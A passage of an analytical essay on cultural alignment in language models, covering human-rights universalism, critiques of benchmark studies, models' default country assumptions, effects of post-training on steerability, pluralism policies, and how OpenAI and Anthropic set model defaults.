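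Donnelly's argument answers Lee and Mahathir better than Sen's history does. A government that uses a modern police force and modern prisons can hardly claim that its traditions make protection against them unnecessary. But Donnelly's argument works best for rights against abuse by the state, and helps less with disagreements about marriage or religion. Wiredu's principle, for example, leaves polygamy to custom, but the United Nations Human Rights Committee said in 2000 that polygamy violates women's dignity and should be abolished.

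The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im is more concerned with whether people will respect rights that seem to come from outside their culture. He wants members of each culture to look for support for human rights in their own traditions, then discuss the remaining differences with others. He discusses the amputation of a thief's hand, which the Qur'an prescribes. Muslims can argue that the conditions for this punishment are so strict that courts should almost never impose it, but An-Na'im doubts that believers could reject it altogether as cruel. So his method can narrow a disagreement about cruelty, but it can't guarantee a shared standard.

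### Agreeing for different reasons

People can accept the same principle without agreeing on why it is right. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights in the 1940s, reported that the participants could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

The American philosopher John Rawls later described a stable form of such agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. For example, a believer may support religious freedom because God wants sincere faith, which nobody can force, while an atheist may support it because people should run their own lives. Each has a moral reason for the principle, and neither has to adopt the other's.

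Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants might tolerate each other only because neither side could win, and persecution would resume once one side became strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting religious freedom even if they gained the power to abolish it. We can't tell from a unanimous vote of governments which kind of agreement they reached, since some may have signed to protect their trade or reputation.

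Rawls designed the idea for citizens of one democratic society, and others, including Donnelly, have extended it to human rights worldwide. When Rawls himself wrote about international relations, he defended a much shorter list of rights than the Universal Declaration's.

People's reasons for accepting a principle still affect how they interpret it. If a cartoonist mocks a prophet, the believer who wants to protect sincere faith might favour a ban, while the atheist who values independence would oppose one, and both could cite religious freedom. An overlapping consensus can therefore give a benchmark a list of principles, but the people who agreed on the list may grade the same reply differently.

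### Does a less Western model violate more human rights?

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) graded language models against human rights charters. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies psychologists have studied far more than others. The study tested whether models less aligned with WEIRD countries also produce more answers that conflict with human rights.

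One study put questions from the latest World Values Survey to five models and compared their answers with those of people in 66 countries. It then ranked the countries by similarity to each model and used Kendall's tau, the rank correlation from the Cultural Alignment Test, to check whether more Western, richer or more democratic countries ranked higher.

Three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it. All three judges were also among the models tested.

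| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "democratic" | Universal Declaration | ASEAN (South-East Asia) | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
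| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that outputs from less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. They conclude that the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs rises with cultural representation. But the 2 to 4 per cent matches these models' gaps from GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. The most Western of the five models tested was GPT-3.5, and Qwen's violation rate was only 0.1 points higher than GPT-3.5's.

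The result also depends on the charter. Averaging the three more Western models and the two less Western ones gives:

| Charter | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 | Qwen and BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| ASEAN | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Arab | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| African | 14.9% | 15.4% |

The less Western models do slightly worse under the Universal Declaration and slightly better under the ASEAN declaration. BLOOM has the most violations of the five models under the Universal Declaration but the second fewest under the Arab charter. Only GPT-4's rank doesn't change, with the fewest violations under every charter.

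GPT-3.5's ASEAN figure is doubtful, because the study names Llama 3 as the worst model under that charter but reports a higher percentage for GPT-3.5. The less Western models would still do better on average if GPT-3.5's true figure were anywhere between GPT-4's and Llama 3's.

These differences are small, and five models are too few to separate the effect of Western values from that of other differences between the models, such as size and safety training. All five are also much weaker than the best models of 2026. A low correlation with Western countries also doesn't show that a model represents other cultures well, because a model that answered at random would have a correlation near zero too.

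The judges' reliability is also uncertain. They agreed with human labels on 91 per cent of 150 answers, but a judge that never found a violation would have been right about 86 per cent of the time if the sample was typical, because only about 14 per cent of all answers counted as violations of the Universal Declaration. The human check covered only the Universal Declaration, not the regional charters.

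Some of the answers counted as violations are descriptive claims, not normative ones. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a breach of political rights. The answer might be false, but saying that a government blocks candidates doesn't endorse the practice. Counting such answers as violations would penalise a model for accurately describing a dictatorship.

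Other answers express a discriminatory view. Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Even these answers are better described as conflicting with human rights than as violating them, since holding an opinion doesn't deprive anyone of a right. GPT-3.5 gave three of the seven examples that Zhou and colleagues list, so a Western model can express such views.

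The study doesn't show that making a model less Western will generally make it worse on human rights, but cultural alignment and human rights do conflict on some questions. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 91 per cent of New Zealanders said never, compared with 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between never and always. A model would score better on a test of cultural alignment with Tajikistan by reproducing that pattern, even though it conflicts with women's rights to equality and security.

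A test of cultural knowledge creates no such conflict. A model can report the Tajik figures accurately and still tell a husband who asks for advice that he must not beat his wife, which nearly a quarter of the Tajik respondents would also have told him.

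## Which culture should a model assume, and who decides?

Most of the tests so far name a country in the prompt or state its norm. A real user may type "Should I correct my coworker in front of the team?" without saying where the team is. The model then has to guess a country, give advice that works in several, or ask.

### The countries models pick

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested which countries models choose when the prompt does not specify a place. They used GPT-5.1 to help write 1,320 questions about culture, such as what role neighbours play or which traditional dances exist. They translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight models, telling them to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. Another model recorded the places in each reply, with 98 per cent accuracy on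 a sample of 264.

Most replies were about a country where the prompt's language is official. The table shows how often this happened, and how often each model mentioned Japan or the United States when the prompt was in a language that isn't official there. Each model produced at most 31,680 replies.

| Model | Country where the language is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
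|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3 Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan leads in mentions for five models and the United States for two. The totals, 13,261 to 9,518, exaggerate Japan's lead, because 2,893 of its mentions came from English prompts, where the United States doesn't count as foreign. In the 22 languages where both countries are foreign, each leads in 11. Still, Japan comes up strangely often in English, with 27 mentions for every 100 replies, compared with 31 for all the countries where English is official combined.

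The share of replies about the language's own countries varied from 31 per cent in English to 83 per cent in Assamese. Replies in languages with more text on the web generally covered a wider range of countries.

These results are limited evidence about how models give advice, because the models were told to choose a place. A model might pick Japan as a good example of traditional dance without assuming that the user lives there. The culture that models favour also depends on the test. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose among 12 cultures with no information about the user. Britain and the United States together received about 35 per cent of the choices, about twice what they would have received if the choices had been spread evenly.

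In *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues at Google Research asked 32 models 44 factual questions in 12 languages without specifying a country. The answers vary by country, as with the emergency phone number or the end of the tax year, and annotators supplied them for 49 places. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer would fit by coincidence 26 per cent of the time, but it appeared in 50 per cent of replies. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

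Some of that 24-point excess is harmless, because a reply counts even if the American answer is only one item in a list. In one example, a user writing in Korean asks for their international phone code. The reply explains that it depends on the location and lists the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, which seems reasonable. But in 6.5 per cent of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. In another 8.7 per cent, the answer suited the United States and only some of the places where people speak the language. For example, 911 is the right emergency number for a Spanish speaker in Mexico, but Spain uses 112.

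Models also favoured some countries over others with the same language. French prompts produced too many answers for France and too few for Haiti and Mali. Countries with larger populations generally did better.

### What training does to the default

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training trains it further on example replies and people's preferences. The part of post-training that teaches the model to follow requests is called instruction tuning.

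Fernandez de Landa's team compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models, using only English prompts. After tuning, six of the eight named more countries, but seven spread their answers less evenly, with more answers going to the United States and Japan. Llama 3.1 8B went from 109 places to 174, while its evenness score fell from 0.78 to 0.66 (1 means it named every place equally often). In four OLMo models, most of the change came when the models learned to imitate example replies. The base models had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question, which may account for part of the change.

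Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar bias towards the United States. Tuning led models to give more answers per question, often including the American one. The longer lists also reduced the bias between countries that share a language, which made the models somewhat fairer to Haiti.

The developer's country may matter too. According to *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), post-training made models from all three Western labs in the study less favourable to China in English, and models from three of the four Chinese labs more favourable.

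A default does less harm if users can easily override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can also make a default harder to override. They used CDEval, the benchmark built on Hofstede's dimensions. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one for each end of a dimension. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one end, such as individualism. They left all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the preference would spread to new subjects.

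Well before the models had seen all the training questions once, they were choosing the trained side on nearly all the questions held back for testing, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. A prompt could describe a collectivist principle and instruct a model to follow it, and the model would still choose the individualist action.

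The models might have been refusing to follow the instruction, or they might have lost track of which action was collectivist. To find out, the researchers described a view and asked which of the two actions expressed it. On most of the questions where the instruction had failed, the models got this wrong too. Extra training on matching views to actions raised Llama's scores on both the matching task and following the instruction from near zero to over 90 per cent, and Llama mostly kept its default. The prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

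The mathematics of post-training shows how a modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in a model. A common method rewards the replies that raters prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its base version. If one reply earns Δ more reward than another, the best policy under this method satisfies

new odds = old odds × *e*^(βΔ),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take the invented Korean split again, 70 to 30 in favour of waiting for a private moment. In the standard model of such preferences, Δ is the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. A base model that favours neither course would end up like this:

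| β | Odds of advising the user to wait | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 99% |

With a β of 5, almost nobody would hear the view that 30 per cent of Koreans hold.

Dierking and colleagues propose a correction in which the developer sets a target share for each view and training penalises the model for departing from those shares. In preliminary tests on one small model, the correction moved its answers closer to the target. The developer still has to decide whether the target should be 70 to 30, an even split or something else.

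These experiments used deliberately one-sided training, while companies train their models towards many goals at once. The experiments show that the damage can happen, but not how much of it has happened to any commercial model.

### Four policies for the user who names no country

One policy is to infer the culture from the user's language or location. Models already do this to some extent. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that even generic requests for advice got culturally different answers in different languages. But a user in Seoul might write in English because her employer is Dutch, and get advice suited to neither country. French is an official language in 29 countries, so a French prompt doesn't identify one either. Location is a better clue for emergency numbers, but it would mislead the model if she wanted advice about a video call with a coworker in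 Amsterdam.

Models also don't make full use of clues about a user's culture. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models use the measurement units that suit a user's apparent background. The models could infer the background but often failed to act on it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found that stating the culture in the prompt significantly improved local answers, so for now a user who wants Korean advice will probably get a better answer by mentioning Korea.

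Following a clue about culture is close to what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls steerable pluralism. A steerable model faithfully reflects whatever perspective the prompt specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value. If the user asks how a typical Korean office worker would handle the mistake, the model answers from that perspective. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. Here, "Korean" would hide the 30 people in 100 who would speak up. Steerability also doesn't help a user who specifies no perspective, unless the model guesses one for her.

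Another policy is to present every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The user would read the case for hinting, for speaking plainly in private, and for speaking up in the meeting. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such replies.

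It is hard to say where the range should end. If popularity were enough, a reply about marriage in Tajikistan would have to include the view that a man may sometimes beat his wife, since most respondents there didn't rule it out. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude answers for safety, but then the developer decides what is reasonable. A list of views is also useless in an emergency. If the coworker is about to send customers' bank details to the wrong address, the user needs only to be told to stop him. Even a good list would earn no credit in the main score of a benchmark such as CultureLens.

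A model could instead give each answer as often as members of a population would, an approach called distributional pluralism. Of every 100 Korean users, 70 would then be told "wait" and 30 would be told "speak up". This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it leaves the advice a user gets to chance.

Someone also has to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general chatbot should match. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are Korean and half are Dutch, and 70 per cent of the Koreans but only 20 per cent of the Dutch would wait. The pooled figure is 45 per cent, so a model that matched it would advise waiting much less often than Koreans would choose to wait and much more often than the Dutch would.

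The remaining policy is for the model to ask the user, who could say where they work and whether anyone else would hear the criticism. This is worthwhile when the reply would change the advice and the user has time to answer. Someone who needs an ambulance doesn't, and "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico" would serve them better than a question. Even a model that asks has a default, because it has to decide which details to ask about.

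In the coworker example, the best reply probably gives provisional advice and asks a question. The model can suggest raising the mistake plainly but in private, explain that privacy matters most where public criticism is humiliating, and ask whether the mistake can wait until after the meeting. She can use this advice immediately and correct the model if it has misjudged her office.

### Fair procedures instead of one true morality

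Developers have to choose a default even though their users disagree about morality. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that theorists' main task should be to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. Even a developer who had discovered the true morality couldn't prove it to everyone, and would be imposing it on people with reasonable doubts.

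Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment from Rawls in which nobody knows what position they will occupy in society. The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

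The veil of ignorance offers some help with the coworker. Someone choosing the chatbot's default behind the veil would not know whether they will be the user, the coworker or a customer whose savings are at risk, or whether the office is in Seoul or Amsterdam. They would probably reject a default of always speaking up in the meeting, because they might be the coworker, and one of always keeping quiet, because they might be the customer. This method leaves much open, including how to phrase the criticism, but it takes account of people who aren't in the conversation.

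One objection to Gabriel's approach is that people disagree about fairness, which is itself a moral idea. India and China would together have over a third of the votes on a chatbot's principles if every person in the world had one vote, but Iceland would have as much say as India if every country had one. Some people would give more weight to elders or religious scholars. A procedure can't settle who should take part in it, so Gabriel has to choose at least one standard without a vote. He could reply that people are more likely to agree on a few standards of fairness than on a complete morality. That is probably true, but relying on those standards makes his approach less neutral than it first appears.

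A fair procedure can also produce an unfair result. If most people in an office vote that the youngest woman should always take the minutes, the vote doesn't give her a reason to accept the task. Gabriel can answer that she wouldn't endorse the rule on reflection. But then every dissenter seems to have a veto, unless someone makes another moral judgement about which objections are reasonable.

His argument is most convincing where reasonable people rank the same values differently, as they do with honesty and tact. It is weaker for a question such as whether a husband may beat his wife, where the developer has good grounds to refuse regardless of how people vote.

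*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) develops the proposal, saying that the best principles would probably come from a fair process of social deliberation and might vary somewhat with local customs. It expresses the hope that developers will gather views from representative samples or from the communities their systems affect most. These groups can give different advice, because a representative sample of Koreans would include few of the migrant workers whom a rule about Korean offices might affect most.

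### Tests built by the communities concerned

The same argument applies to benchmarks, since developers also use an answer key as a target. People who live in a community are more likely to notice when a key is wrong, as the Korean students did with NormAd. They will also be affected by the advice that models trained on the key give. Supporters of "cultural safety" in health care made a similar argument.

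Giving a community control still leaves open who speaks for it. Organisers tend to recruit people who have time, education and an internet connection, and those people may not share the views of their poorer neighbours. Builders can reduce this problem by reporting who wrote each question and recording disagreements instead of deleting disputed items.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that 261 Indian experts wrote for the company. The experts included journalists, linguists, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies Odishan temples. The test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, an expert wrote an ideal answer and a list of weighted criteria, and other experts reviewed them. A model grades each reply, and the score is the share of available points it earns.

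This gives local people much more say than they had in NormAd. But OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, so the scores measure how models handle difficult questions, not how often Indian users get a good answer. OpenAI also warns that this selection may disadvantage its own models against other companies' models, and that the scores can't be used to rank languages because each language has different questions.

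An expert's ideal answer works well as ground truth for temple architecture. It is more doubtful for "Law & Ethics" or "Everyday Life", two of the ten subjects. One of the experts is a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equity. An Indian who defends caste customs might write a very different ideal answer to a question about marriage, and peer reviewers would have to choose between the two or look for a compromise. Many people would prefer the campaigner's answer because they consider it more just rather than more typical of India.

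### What developers say they do

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec has a few hard rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, and a larger number of defaults. A default is the assistant's best guess when neither the user nor the developer of an app has stated a preference, so a user who doesn't say where she works will get a default.

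OpenAI accepts that many questions have no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that a more intelligent model wouldn't change this. It wants models to follow a ranked set of instructions rather than choose which ones to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. Otherwise, it says, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This is a good reason to let users override defaults. But choosing a default also involves a moral judgement, and a user who doesn't notice the default won't think to override it. The policy also depends on models remaining steerable, and the experiments on default collapse show that they may not.

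OpenAI's employees write the Model Spec. Any of them can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version.

The public has had some influence. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best reply is a matter of opinion, ranking four replies to each prompt and explaining their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

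The 80 per cent is an average, which OpenAI breaks down by section of the Spec, not by country. If Americans had agreed 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 75 per cent, the average would have been the same. The company released the data, so other researchers can look for such gaps.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or as infeasible. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified the sections on safety limits and truthfulness in the September 2025 update, partly in response to this exercise. OpenAI concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone where cultures are divided, and says that future work could define several defaults for different value systems.

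Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. The 2023 version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources, and included instructions for the model to consider how non-Western audiences might react. Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained an experimental model on the results. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, in which it asks its model, Claude, to emphasise cooperation and terms that a wide range of people could accept where ethical traditions disagree. This is close to Gabriel's position, although Anthropic's staff wrote the document and no worldwide procedure approved it.

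Governments are also asking for models that suit their own countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI should reflect local norms and values, and describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. It allows localisation to change the language or tone of ChatGPT's replies but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". That rule would stop a government from having ChatGPT misstate the country's history. It doesn't settle what to tell the user in Seoul, because advising her to hint and advising a Dutch user to speak plainly are consistent with the same facts. If OpenAI made a Korean version, someone would still have to decide whether it should advise hinting by default, and whether to ask Korea's government, managers or junior staff.
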